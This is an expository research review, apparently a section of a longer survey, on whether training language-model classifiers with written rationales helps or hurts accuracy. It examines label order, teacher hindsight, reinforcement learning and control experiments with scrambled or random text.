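| 7 billion | 88.51 | 80.02 | 84.42 |
| 32 billion | 91.38 | 87.03 | 89.88 |

Label-first training beat rationale-first training at every size, so something besides the content and length of the rationales must matter. But label-first training never matched label-only training. The long rationales probably did outweigh the label in the loss, since Shi and colleagues beat label-only training once they averaged the label and rationale losses separately.

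Another of their comparisons better isolates the effect of order. A student trained on labels and rationales as separate tasks can give the label at once or write a rationale first, so the researchers could test both on the same trained model. With separately averaged losses, writing the rationale first lowered the score from 77.03 to 65.50 for the smallest student, from 88.81 to 81.81 for the seven-billion-parameter one and from 91.78 to 88.08 for the largest. The weights were identical, so the drop came from how the model was used. Before any training, the two larger models had scored between one and two points higher when they reasoned first, so writing before answering is not harmful in itself.

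### Training with hindsight and predicting without it

A mismatch between training and use would explain the order effect. A rationale-first student learns to predict the label from a text whose writer knew it, but in use has only its own attempt at such a text:

In training: r comes from q(r | x, y), and the student learns p(y | x, r)

In use: r̂ comes from p(r | x), and the student applies p(y | x, r̂)

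The first line conditions q on y, and the second has no y to condition on. Suppose GPT-5.2 explains a case of dementia with a paragraph that begins, "This man has several factors that plausibly precede dementia." That sentence already reveals the label, so the student learns that such openings are always followed by a 1. This pattern holds in the training data but doesn't help the student classify a new patient. There, the student has to generate an opening that implies a label before it has gone through the evidence, and the rest of the paragraph and the label then follow from that opening. In label-first training, the label depends only on the record, both in training and in use.

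*One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem outside medicine. The student learns from the teacher to justify a known answer, but it isn't given the answer when it is used. In the method studied, the student writes its own solution, and the teacher, a copy of the same model with extra information, supplies a target probability for each token. When the extra information was the correct answer, the student's average accuracy over four tasks rose only from 21.2% to 22.6%. When the teacher instead used a prompt learned from labelled examples, the average reached 53.9%.

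This is weaker evidence for the hindsight explanation than it looks. On the two tasks that Ma and colleagues examined closely, the answer-shown teacher already agreed with the student on at least 85% of the most likely next tokens, so the student could learn little from it, with or without hindsight. With a second base model, the same kind of teacher also produced one of the best mathematics scores.

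Seeing the correct label should change a teacher's rationale most when the teacher could not have found that label itself. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares rationales about an image's persuasiveness that the same teacher wrote with and without the correct label. The two sets agreed by about 92% on two automatic measures of similarity in meaning, but such measures tend to run high for any two texts about the same picture. More importantly, the comparison covers only cases that the teacher labeled correctly unaided, where knowing the answer should change little. Dementia is a harder test because even the best model among the 504 configurations missed about half of the future cases. GPT-5.2 must therefore often have explained an outcome that it would not have predicted.

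How the teacher uses the correct label also matters. *JPO* (2026), a system for predicting criminal judgments, also relies on a teacher that sees the correct judgment. By default, the teacher reasoned backwards from the verdict. When *JPO* required it to reason forwards from the facts of the case, the fine-tuned student's score for predicting sentences rose from 0.404 to 0.422.

A second test showed a larger difference. Legal experts changed one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The final model changed its output in the legally expected direction in 60% of cases when the teacher had worked backwards, and in 83% when it had worked forwards. Both teachers knew the judgment, so it is possible to limit the damage without hiding the label.

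Label-first training also has a mismatch, which affects the explanation. The student is trained to explain correct labels, but in use it must explain its own label, right or wrong. Hasan, Bashier and colleagues (2025) call this exposure bias in *Reason2Decide*. Their task was to choose among 12 levels of care, from staying at home to going to an emergency department at once, using notes that nurses took on a telephone health line in Alberta. A language model that was given the correct choice wrote the rationales.

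Their student first learned to write rationales. It then learned to predict the label from the note alone and, as a separate task, to explain a given label. The given labels were all correct at first, but the researchers gradually substituted the student's own predictions until these made up 90% of them. For a T5 model with 250 million parameters, macro-F1 was 57.10 with label-only training, 57.28 with rationales but no substitution, and 59.92 with both, so nearly all of the gain depended on the substitution. On yes-or-no biomedical questions, the substitution made almost no difference (68.06 without and 68.02 with), though that test had only 82 questions.

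An odd side effect of the remedy is that when the student's own label is wrong, Hasan and colleagues train it to follow that label with the rationale for the correct one. This could make the student's errors easier to notice, or simply make its explanations contradict its labels.

### True reasons that carry little information

Su and colleagues had a clinical expert rate a sample of the rationales to check whether the dementia results had a simpler explanation, that the rationales were bad. The average ratings for logic, biomedical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record ranged from 7.00 to 8.67, apparently out of 10. The expert also confirmed that the rationales contained no invented evidence. One person's ratings of a sample are limited support, but they don't suggest that the rationales were nonsense.

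A rationale can earn such ratings and still be nearly useless for classification. Take an invented risk factor that appears in the records of 80% of the people who develop dementia. A rationale that cites it is true, and a doctor would nod at it. But suppose the factor also appears in the records of 70% of the controls. Before looking at the record, the chance of dementia in this dataset is 20.7%. Once we know that the factor is present, it becomes

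P(dementia | factor) = (0.8 × 0.207) / (0.8 × 0.207 + 0.7 × 0.793) ≈ 0.23

The reason changed the estimate by about two percentage points. A classifier that relied on it alone would have a ROC-AUC of (0.8 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.55, barely better than chance. The expert could not have noticed this weakness while rating one rationale at a time, because it is visible only in the records of the controls.

Ten independent factors, each as weak as this one, would together raise a person's chance of dementia to about 50%. But combining them requires weighting each factor by how much more common it is among cases than among controls. Label-only training rewards a student for getting those weights right, but a rationale that lists hypertension, diabetes and depression as contributing factors doesn't contain them.

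The dementia data include real reasons of this kind. The prompt for GPT-5.2 suggested discussing age, which is a major risk factor for dementia in general. But the researchers had matched controls to cases by age, so age does little to distinguish them in these data. The best free-rationale model made a similar mistake when it predicted no dementia for some patients who later developed it. Despite their hypertension, diabetes, depression and slow responses on cognitive tests, it reasoned that their records contained no diagnosis of dementia. No record in the dataset contained one, because the researchers had removed everything from the year before diagnosis onwards, so its absence could not help distinguish cases from controls.

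The best free-rationale model raised 86 false alarms and missed 112 cases, compared with 26 false alarms and 98 missed cases for the best label-only model. The free-rationale model made 198 errors in total, slightly more than the 190 or so it would have made by predicting that nobody would develop dementia. The rationales for many of its false alarms cited smoking, high body weight or abnormal blood fats.

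Su and colleagues also compared each model's average score for people with and without a given condition. The label-only model's average was 0.556 higher for people with delirium and 0.510 higher for people with Parkinson's disease. Among the test cases, 83.3% of people with delirium and 72.7% of those with Parkinson's went on to develop dementia, though these groups may be small, since the analysis included any condition with at least ten people. The free-rationale model also gave higher scores for these conditions, but its list of leading conditions included disorders of the cornea, lung disease and duodenal ulcers, which are signs of poor health in general.

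On this account, label-first training should do less harm, though Su and colleagues did not try it. A label-first student may write equally weak reasons, but it writes them after the label, whereas a rationale-first student chooses the label with those reasons already in its context.

### Rationales as worked examples

Su and colleagues also used rationales without any training. They gave the base models a prompt with five worked examples, each containing a health record, reasoning by GPT-5.4 and a probability of dementia, and then asked about new people. The mean ROC-AUC was 0.552 when the models gave only a probability, 0.563 when they reasoned first without examples, and 0.648 with the examples.

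They conclude that the rationales contain useful information and that the harm comes from training on them. The experiment supports this only in part, because it has no version with the same five records and probabilities but without the reasoning, and these may have helped by themselves. In these runs the models typed their probabilities as text, which tends to produce round numbers and many ties. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, it never typed a probability above 0.35 without examples but went as high as 0.85 with them, so part of the improvement could come from using a wider range of probabilities.

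The reasoning did change, however. With the examples, 99% of Qwen3-8B's rationales mentioned cognitive tests, up from 70%, and 80% mentioned delirium or other neurological signs, up from 13%. These are closer to the conditions the best label-only model relied on. The trained models were scored differently, so an exact comparison isn't possible, but five examples in a prompt gave a higher mean than fine-tuning on thousands of rationales (0.604 at best).

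The order of rationale and label should also matter less without training on hindsight, and an earlier prompting experiment suggests that it does. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both since superseded, label documents and quote the passages that supported the label. They used 300 items from each of five datasets. The order made no significant difference for Gemini. GPT-4 was 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points more accurate on four of the datasets when it gave the label first, and 1.8 points less accurate on the fifth.

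## Which classification tasks gain and which lose

Training student models to write a rationale before answering made them worse at predicting dementia, but the same training format greatly improves arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues trained students the same way on 18 datasets, so their results can be used to compare the tasks that gain with those that lose.

### The same training on 18 datasets

Four of the datasets contain arithmetic word problems, and four test scientific or everyday knowledge. The other ten cover sentiment, topics, paraphrases, natural language inference, word senses and sentences with a blank that could stand for either of two people. GPT-3.5 wrote the 20,000 rationales for each dataset without seeing the labels, so hindsight is less likely to have caused losses here than in the dementia experiment. Zhu and colleagues then compared rationale-first and label-only training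 on LLaMA-2-7B, Meta's open language model from 2023.

At test time, each student answered every question ten times with some randomness, and its most frequent answer counted. This should favour the rationale-first student over the label-only student, which has no rationales, because voting averages over different rationales and reduces the effect of a bad one.

Accuracy rose by more than 40 percentage points on all four arithmetic datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It also rose on both parts of ARC, a collection of science exam questions, but fell on 11 other datasets. In the arithmetic datasets, the student has to calculate a number rather than choose a category from a fixed list, so a fairer count for classification leaves them out, giving 11 losses among 14 datasets.

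Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, which asks whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, but by a negligible 0.2 points on CR, a set of product reviews. Zhu and colleagues also tried other learning rates and training lengths on three datasets and compared the best students of each kind. The loss on QQP shrank to 4.7 points, so about half of the original loss came from the training settings. The gain on GSM8K stayed the same.

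On six of the datasets, Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other students (Qwen-7B, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B) and two stronger teachers (LLaMA-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini). In every case, rationales still lowered accuracy on some tasks. Using prompts written by two other people, or training on several datasets at once, did not change which of the tested tasks gained and which lost. But all of these models are now old. The original work dates from January 2024, and the largest student had 13 billion parameters.

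### Calibration

To measure calibration, Zhu and colleagues took the share of the ten votes that went to the winning answer as the student's confidence. The rationale-first student was better calibrated than the label-only one on 12 of the 18 datasets. These are the average calibration errors (ECE) on the five datasets where calibration improved most:

| LLaMA-2-7B | Label only | Rationale, then label |
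|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.105 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.506 | 0.059 |

Label-only training made the model wildly overconfident on these datasets, and rationales prevented that. However, four of the five are the arithmetic datasets, where the label-only student was often wrong. Across all 18, the fall in calibration error follows the change in accuracy closely, with a correlation of 0.97:

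fall in ECE = 0.7479 × change in accuracy + 0.0456

Zhu and colleagues think task difficulty drives both accuracy and calibration. But much of the relationship between the two may be arithmetic. When a student is overconfident in every bin, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If accuracy then rises by 50 points and confidence stays the same, ECE falls by 0.50 even though the student is no better at judging its own answers.

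The constant in the formula means that calibration should improve slightly even when accuracy doesn't change, and should get worse only when accuracy falls by more than about 6 points (0.0456 / 0.7479 ≈ 0.061). Zhu and colleagues suggest that label-only training keeps reducing its loss by raising the student's confidence in labels it already gets right, and that a long rationale in the target hinders this. The voting may also help calibration, since different rationales can lead to different answers and split the vote.

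### Blank rationales and wrong ones

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the harm comes from the extra text or from its meaning. On QQP, the fill-in-the-blank dataset Winogrande and a word-sense dataset, they replaced each rationale with a fixed run of meaningless numbered tokens, about as long as the average rationale for that dataset (32 to 55 tokens). Accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level on all three, and they concluded that the meaning of the rationales causes the harm.

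The control leaves another explanation open. A student model can soon learn to reproduce a fixed sequence perfectly, after which the sequence adds almost nothing to the loss and only the label remains to learn. A real rationale differs between examples, so its loss continues to compete with the label's throughout training. Shuffled or random text would be a stricter control because it stays hard to predict.

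Zhu and colleagues also examined 100 test examples that the label-only student got right and the rationale-first student got wrong. In 57 of them, the rationale was illogical. For example, one sentence says that Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because one of them wakes up late. The student reasoned that "the other person" wakes up late and chose Hunter. Another 23 rationales only restated the question, and 18 made sense but missed the point. The label contradicted the rationale in only two cases. In nearly every case, then, the rationale either contained the mistake or failed to prevent it. Because the sample includes only the rationale-first student's wrong answers, it can't show how often equally poor rationales are followed by correct ones.

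Some of these errors may come less from faulty logic than from a dataset's labeling conventions. One news item reported that the computer company Sun Microsystems had postponed a user conference. The student's rationale was that this concerned a company's decisions, so it answered "business", as many people would have, but the correct label was "science and technology". Similarly, the student labeled a question about which position Willie Davis played in baseball as "entity", when the correct label was "human beings". A student can learn such conventions from thousands of labels, but not from a sensible argument about one item.

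The rationales also did not always work through a problem gradually. Zhu and colleagues cut a rationale off at successive points, had the model answer 100 times from each point, and counted the correct answers. The count fluctuated and then jumped once, at the point that led to the final answer. It should have climbed steadily if each step contributed something.

### Does difficulty predict the gain?

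Zhu and colleagues argue that rationales help more on harder tasks. They compared three measures of difficulty with the change in accuracy. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales had no correlation with the change (0.001). The length of the rationales that LLaMA-2 wrote before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.71, and label-only accuracy, which is lower on harder tasks, had a correlation of 0.93.

The line for LLaMA-2's rationales is

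change in accuracy = 0.0029 × length − 0.5567

with length apparently in characters. The predicted change is zero at a length of 192 (0.5567 / 0.0029), and a task whose rationales average 300 characters should gain about 31 points.

The line for label-only accuracy contains a mistake. It reads

change in accuracy = 0.8031 × label-only accuracy + 0.6730

This would mean that easier tasks gain more, contrary to the text. A task with a label-only accuracy of 90% would gain an impossible 140 points. Zhu and colleagues print the same formula in the published conference version, but a caption there notes that the accuracy axis of the plot is reversed, which probably explains the lost minus sign. The formula should presumably be

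change in accuracy = 0.6730 − 0.8031 × label-only accuracy

A task with a baseline accuracy of 50% should gain 27 points, and one at 95% should lose 9. The predicted gain is zero at about 84% (0.6730 / 0.8031).

This looks like a handy rule: train on labels first, and add rationales only if accuracy stays below 84%. But label-only accuracy appears on both sides of the formula, since the change is rationale-first accuracy minus label-only accuracy. Moving it to one side gives

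rationale-first accuracy = 0.6730 + 0.1969 × label-only accuracy

As label-only accuracy rises from 20% to 95%, the predicted rationale-first accuracy rises only from 71% to 86%. Even if the two accuracies were unrelated, low label-only scores would tend to go with large gains because they leave more room for improvement. The arithmetic datasets, which have very large gains, probably also strongly influence the line.

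Zhu and colleagues report that the relationship also held on two more datasets, one for classifying sentences from film reviews as subjective or not, and one for working out which way up a coin lies after a series of possible flips. But the relationship fits other experiments badly. The small T5 student that Hsieh and colleagues trained had a label-only accuracy of about 44% on ANLI, so the formula predicts a gain of about 32 points, but rationale-first training made almost no difference. That student may have been too small to write useful rationales, in which case the gain depends on the student as well as the task. Dementia prediction is another hard task that didn't gain. The arithmetic problems are hard because their answers depend on intermediate results.

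### Reinforcement learning with and without reasoning

In all of these experiments the student imitates a teacher's text, which may be unsuitable for it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The student writes several answers to the same question, a program checks each one against the correct label, and training makes the better answers more likely. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, used this method to train image classifiers with and without written reasoning. Each answer gets a reward R, mainly for having the right label, and training adjusts the student according to the answer's advantage over the others in its group:

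Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the student learns nothing from that image. The content of the student's reasoning isn't rewarded, and the student writes the same kind of reasoning in training as in use, so any loss of accuracy from reasoning can't be due to the teacher's hindsight.

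Li and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with two billion parameters, on four images per class from each of 11 datasets. The model had to pick each image's class from a list. One version reasoned before answering and received an additional reward for following the format. The other had to give only the label and received no reward if it added any other words.

| Training | Average of 11 collections | Cars | Satellite photos | Pets |
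|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.21% | 35.77% | 45.68% | 73.89% |
| Supervised, label-only | 70.65% | 71.13% | 75.16% | 85.80% |
| Reinforcement, reasoning first | 81.25% | 80.24% | 49.46% | 87.24% |
| Reinforcement, label only | 84.39% | 92.50% | 58.02% | 86.13% |

The paper states that training without reasoning did better on 10 of the 11 datasets, but its results show nine wins, a tie on aircraft and a loss on pets. The cars dataset accounts for more than a third of the total difference. Training with reasoning was also far slower, taking 1,587 minutes on ImageNet compared with 94 without it.

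The gap of more than ten points between the second and third rows need not come from reasoning, because the last row shows that reinforcement learning can produce the whole gain without it. The supervised baseline was also weak, scoring 41.60% on ImageNet, compared with 70.80% for the untrained model.

The two-billion-parameter student didn't reason much anyway. It often wrote little more than "This is a photo of" and the name of the class. During training, its answers suddenly became much shorter at certain points, and its accuracy rose at the same time. A larger student, with seven billion parameters, wrote more meaningful reasoning. Li and colleagues compared both sizes on other tasks too, and added a version that gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards:

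| Task | Student size (parameters) | Reasoning first | Answer first | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (four collections) | 2 billion | 71.55% | not reported | 78.91% |
| | 7 billion | 77.29% | 80.85% | 81.93% |
| Spatial questions | 2 billion | 70.36% | 73.65% | 76.76% |
| | 7 billion | 80.36% | 81.61% | 80.67% |
| Visual puzzles | 2 billion | 52.50% | 64.70% | 70.85% |
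| | 7 billion | 66.60% | 80.45% | 80.65% |
| Mathematics with pictures | 2 billion | 44.90% | 48.50% | 48.80% |
| | 7 billion | 64.60% | 62.00% | 59.10% |

Only the larger student gained from reasoning first, and only in mathematics. Its largest gain there was on word problems, from 56.45% to 68.28%. In classification, reasoning first lowered the larger student's score by 4.6 points and the smaller student's by 7.4.

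The order of reasoning and answer also mattered here, even though no teacher had supplied reasoning written in hindsight. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning before the answer slows learning. One possible reason is that all the words in a response share the same advantage, so useful and useless reasoning get equal credit when the label is right. Some of the harm also occurs when the trained model is used. When the researchers replaced the larger reasoning-first student's reasoning with an empty space, its score on the puzzles rose from 66.60% to 76.85%, still below the 80.65% of the student trained without reasoning.

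### Later results on images and text

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, returned to supervised training with the same two-billion-parameter model, using four collections (aircraft, flowers, cars and pets) and rationales written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy was 80.2% with labels alone and 72.0% with rationales. Most of the difference came from cars, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 52.3%. On flowers and pets the two methods were within half a point of each other. Which weights were trained mattered much more than whether rationales were used. With labels alone, average accuracy was 55.6% when the whole model was trained and 80.2% when only a small set of added weights was trained.

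They also used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning of a given length. Accuracy fell as the required length rose from at most 20 characters to between 60 and 80. Their best system, which nominally reasons before it answers, scored 86.5%, against 85.2% for an answer-only version. But it received the length reward only when its reasoning was at most ten characters long, the length of "brown bear", so its higher score is little evidence in favour of written rationales.

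*Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026) is a more serious exception. Its rationales describe the image, name the categories the model is likely to confuse, compare them and choose one. After supervised training on 404 such rationales and a round of reinforcement learning, a three-billion-parameter model beat reinforcement learning without reasoning by 10.05% on categories it had not seen in training. The comparison step could well help, since it brings in what the model knows about, say, two similar flycatchers. However, the reinforcement learning also used pairs of images from the same category and look-alikes from different ones, which the other method did not use, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of those images.

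In text classification, *GenCLS++* (2025) found that including a rationale in reinforcement learning did not seem to improve classification, and that answers sometimes shortened rapidly during training. *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a model for reasoning more could help on complicated visual tasks but hurt on simple ones.

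### Intermediate steps and recognition

A natural explanation is that writing a rationale helps when the answer depends on intermediate results, and is useless or harmful when the student can recognise the answer directly. One arithmetic problem in the paper by Zhu and colleagues asks how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. A rationale can record 6 pages, then 12 a week, then 624 a year. A student that answers directly has to produce 624 without writing down the earlier numbers. Identifying a car's model from a photograph may involve no intermediate results, and a description may leave out the curve of a headlight that distinguishes two models.

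*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) formalizes this idea by treating written reasoning as a way to split one large classification into several smaller ones, which can greatly reduce the error. Suppose a student chooses among 1,000 species in three steps, each with ten options. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets all three right about 86% of the time (0.95³), which is better than choosing directly with 80% accuracy but worse than doing so with 90%. Splitting the task therefore helps when the steps are reliable and the direct choice is inaccurate enough to leave room for improvement.

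This could explain why some multi-step tasks lose accuracy. The visual puzzles need several steps, yet reasoning first lowered even the larger student's score by 14 points. Li and colleagues suggest that the puzzles rely on visual reasoning, which words may distort. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, reports that Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.886 with reasoning and 0.952 without it when the prompt contained four examples. Reasoning made the model worse at recognising palindromes, a task that one can solve letter by letter. The model was already so good at answering directly that writing out steps mostly gave it more chances to make mistakes.

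Some recognition tasks also gain. Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped on only one collection, pets. In Zhu, Su and Liu's results, prompting for reasoning raised accuracy on pets for all five ordinary models they tested, by about 10 points for three of them, although they state that it lowered accuracy on all four of their collections. Perhaps the features of pet breeds are easier to describe than those of cars. In Zhu, Su and Liu's supervised training, though, rationales made no difference on pets.

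The number of categories may also matter. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that reasoning helps models distinguish many emotions but makes them worse at deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Given a clearly favourable review, a reasoning model may mention a weak subplot and occasionally choose the wrong label as a result. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning strategies on ten models and five text datasets. It also found no universal benefit, and identified the subjectivity of the task as an important factor.

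Stronger models gain on a wider range of tasks. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) measured gains of 7 to 12 points from reasoning on a five-way astronomical classification for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model. Among the models that benefited, the stronger ones gained more. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 13 models with a reasoning mode, which improved the accuracy of all 13 on images and of 12 on video. Several of these models did 2.0 to 6.4 points worse with the reasoning prompt and an empty space for the reasoning than with the mode turned off, so the benefit must have come from the text they wrote.

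These results suggest that written reasoning sometimes helps recognition, but they come from models that had not been trained on the task. Fine-tuning on labels could improve the direct answers and remove the advantage of reasoning, as it did for pets. Testing this would require fine-tuning a current reasoning model on the same labels with and without rationales.

Such an experiment would also have to check that the version without reasoning doesn't reason. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning with their reasoning mode turned off, and tested them on competition mathematics. Their answers still grew longer and more reflective. In the largest model, which has eight billion parameters, internal activity moved 56% of the way towards that of the original model's reasoning mode. Li and colleagues' reward prevents this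 in the written output, because a label with any other text around it gets no reward.

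## Whether the meaning of the rationale matters

When training on rationales makes a classifier more accurate, the classifier may have learned something from the reasons in them, or it may have gained simply from having more text to predict, regardless of what the text meant. To tell these apart, researchers replace the rationales with control texts that lack some of their properties. For example, if a classifier trained on rationales with their words in random order is as accurate as one trained on the original rationales, the improvement didn't depend on word order.

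### What each control text isolates

Suppose that the rationale for the bear clip is "A bear has come right up to the house", and that the student learns to write it after the label. During training, the student has to predict this text word by word. Looking closely at the clip makes "bear" easier to predict, and a student that has learned to look for animals may also label clips better. The control texts differ in what the student can use to predict them:

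| Text in place of the rationale | Example for the bear clip | What helps to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filler | The same placeholder tokens for every clip | Memory alone, after a little training |
| Random dictionary words | "teapot ledger violin" | Almost nothing |
| Random words from all the rationales | "parcel dog porch smoke" | The vocabulary of the task |
| Random words from rationales with the same label | "smoke prowling broken" | Vocabulary and the label |
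| Another clip's rationale, same label | "A man is forcing the back window" | Vocabulary, the label and grammar |
| The clip's own rationale, scrambled | "house right a up bear the come to has" | Vocabulary, the label and the clip |
| The clip's own rationale | "A bear has come right up to the house" | All of these, including grammar |

If filler raises accuracy, extra tokens alone are enough to improve it. If dictionary words help where filler doesn't, the text must be hard to predict to help. Any advantage of task words over dictionary words comes from vocabulary, and any advantage of same-label words over task words comes from their link to the label. A scrambled rationale is still connected to the clip, so the intact rationale adds only word order.

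A convenient way to compare experiments is the share of the rationale's gain that a control text keeps:

share kept = (control − label-only) / (rationale − label-only)

If accuracy is 70% with labels alone, 80% with rationales and 78% with scrambled ones, scrambling keeps 8/10, or 80%, of the gain.

Nonsense rationales can do more damage when they come before the label than after it, because the student model must then also generate the nonsense at inference and condition its label on it.

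### Scrambled rationales

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested both positions. They fine-tuned three small language models (GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B) on three multiple-choice datasets. CommonsenseQA has five-choice questions about everyday life, OpenbookQA has four-choice questions about elementary science, and QuaRel has two-choice questions that compare physical quantities, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder is likely to pitch a baseball faster. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a larger model, wrote the rationales after seeing the correct answers.

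The table gives accuracy for GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA and the average over all nine pairs of a student and a question set:

| Training | GPT-2 on CommonsenseQA | Average of nine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Rationale-first | 67.2% | 69.9% |
| Rationale-first, scrambled | 34.6% | 32.7% |
| Label-first | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-first, scrambled | 69.6% | 72.0% |

Training with intact rationales beat label-only training in all nine pairs, whether the label or the rationale came first, and putting the label first always worked better. Shi and colleagues found that both orders lowered accuracy on Chinese text tasks, so rationales seem to be unusually helpful on the question sets used here.

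Scrambling the words after the label kept about 86% of the average gain. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the order and coherence of the words don't matter in this position. That is slightly too strong, because scrambling lowered accuracy in all nine pairs, by 1.2 points on average. They give no error margins, but such a consistent drop is probably real, if small.

Accuracy collapsed when the rationale came before the label and its words were scrambled. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that a rationale-first student has to learn to produce coherent text as well as correct labels. But some of the collapse must have a simpler cause, probably that the students often failed to give a valid answer. On QuaRel, guessing would give 50%, but the three students scored between 20.5% and 45.3%. A student that always picked one of the two choices should not do that badly. The low scores are therefore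 weak evidence of whether the intact rationales had taught the students to reason.

The comparison between the two orders also has a weakness. The rationale for the baseball question begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds". A rationale-first student that learns to write this way will state an answer before giving any reason. If many of the rationales begin like that, the experiment barely tests whether reasoning before answering helps.

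Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether extra tokens alone could explain the gains by having GPT-2 write a fixed run of placeholder tokens before the label. Accuracy improved, sometimes substantially, up to about 11 tokens, then levelled off and fell with longer runs. It never reached the level of training with rationales. The placeholders may have helped because each token gives the model another round of computation before it has to answer. But the blank rationales that Zhu and colleagues used only brought accuracy back to roughly the label-only level.

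### Which words carry the gain

If word order hardly matters in a rationale that follows the label, many of the words may not matter either. Wadhwa and colleagues randomly replaced between 10% and 90% of each rationale's tokens with a placeholder. Replacing up to about 20% barely reduced students' accuracy, whether the rationale came before or after the label. At 60%, rationale-first students did worse than label-only ones, and with heavy masking they often wrote placeholders until they reached the maximum length. Label-first students still gained some accuracy from the rationales at 60%, but beyond that they did about as well as label-only students.

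The researchers then selected the words more carefully. They took a GPT-2 model that had learned to write the rationale first, and estimated how much each rationale token contributed to its final label. The method, called integrated gradients, starts from a neutral input x′, moves to the real input x in p small steps, and averages the effect of token i along the way:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/p) Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/p)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

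Here f is the model's output for the label, and the derivative measures how quickly that output changes with token i. The rationales averaged about 36 tokens, and Wadhwa and colleagues kept the 15 highest-scoring tokens of each. For the baseball question, this left "B because body builders more strength translate throw baseball faster".

Student models that generated these tokens after the label averaged 74.2% over the nine pairs, slightly better than with full rationales. Scrambling the tokens lowered the average only to 73.8%. Although keeping 15 of 36 tokens removes nearly 60% of the text, a good selection preserved the whole gain, while random masking lost part or all of it.

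Words chosen by people improved accuracy less than the computed tokens did. Paid annotators read about 2,000 QuaRel rationales and chose up to 15 words from each that seemed necessary for answering the question. Average accuracy on QuaRel was 69.8% with labels alone, 73.4% with the annotators' words, 76.9% with full rationales and 77.7% with the 15 computed tokens. The annotators' choices included 59% of the computed tokens, and 73% of the words they chose were among those tokens. These figures imply that they chose only about 12 tokens per question, which could explain part of the gap in accuracy between their words and the 15 computed tokens.

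In the last control, the student wrote the 15 words closest in meaning to the correct answer, according to Word2Vec, a program that places words used in similar contexts near each other. For "bookstore", these might include "library" and "shop". The average was 64.8%, within a tenth of a point of the average with labels alone. These words depend only on the answer, which the student has already written when it has to predict them, so it can guess them without understanding anything about the question.

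Scrambling a rationale also leaves some of its meaning intact. A reader can still see the reason in "body builders more strength throw baseball faster". The students needed words that connected the question to its answer, but not grammar or a sequence of steps.

### Random words and conversation ratings

Shah, Cogill and colleagues at Amazon (2025) went further in *Regularization Through Reasoning* and replaced the explanations with words unrelated to the example. They trained Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, to rate conversations separately for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. The conversations came from six collections, which included chats with AI models, questions about Amazon products and film dialogue. Each collection had 10,000 conversations for training and 5,000 for testing. The main result is that training with explanations gave a lower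 test loss than training on labels alone for all 18 combinations of quality and collection.

Shah and colleagues tried the random texts on naturalness, using a mixture of the six collections. They made five kinds:

- random dictionary words;
- words drawn from all the explanations, without common words such as "the";
- words drawn only from explanations that accompanied the same rating;
- two further versions, one drawn from all explanations and one from explanations with the same rating, in which words that occur more often in the explanations also occur more often in the random text.

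The second kind, called "shuffle", uses words that could come from any explanation in the data, whereas the scrambled rationales of Wadhwa and colleagues kept the words written about each question. The explanation or random text apparently came after the rating.

The measure is mean squared error, the average squared distance between the student's rating and the reference rating, so lower is better. Besides the six collections, Shah and colleagues tested the students on 500 conversations rated by experts. These are the averages over all seven test sets, with the share of the gain that each text kept:

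| Text written with the rating | Mean squared error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (label-only) | 0.0179 | 0% |
| Dictionary words | 0.0168 | 21% |
| Words from all explanations, by frequency | 0.0160 | 35% |
| Words from same-rating explanations, by frequency | 0.0159 | 37% |
| Words from all explanations | 0.0154 | 45% |
| Words from same-rating explanations | 0.0150 | 53% |
| Real explanations | 0.0124 | 100% |

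Dictionary words helped a little on average, but Shah and colleagues report that on three of the collections, training with these words was no better than label-only training, or slightly worse. Words from the explanations helped about twice as much as dictionary words. Drawing them from explanations with the same rating added little. Matching the rating added almost nothing when the words followed their natural frequencies, which should make their link to the rating stronger.

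On the expert-rated set, the error was 0.0175 with labels alone, 0.0117 with real explanations and 0.0118 with random words drawn from all explanations. The near-tie between real explanations and random words could well be luck, especially with only 500 conversations. Drawing the random words according to their natural frequencies is a small change, yet it raised the error to 0.0141.

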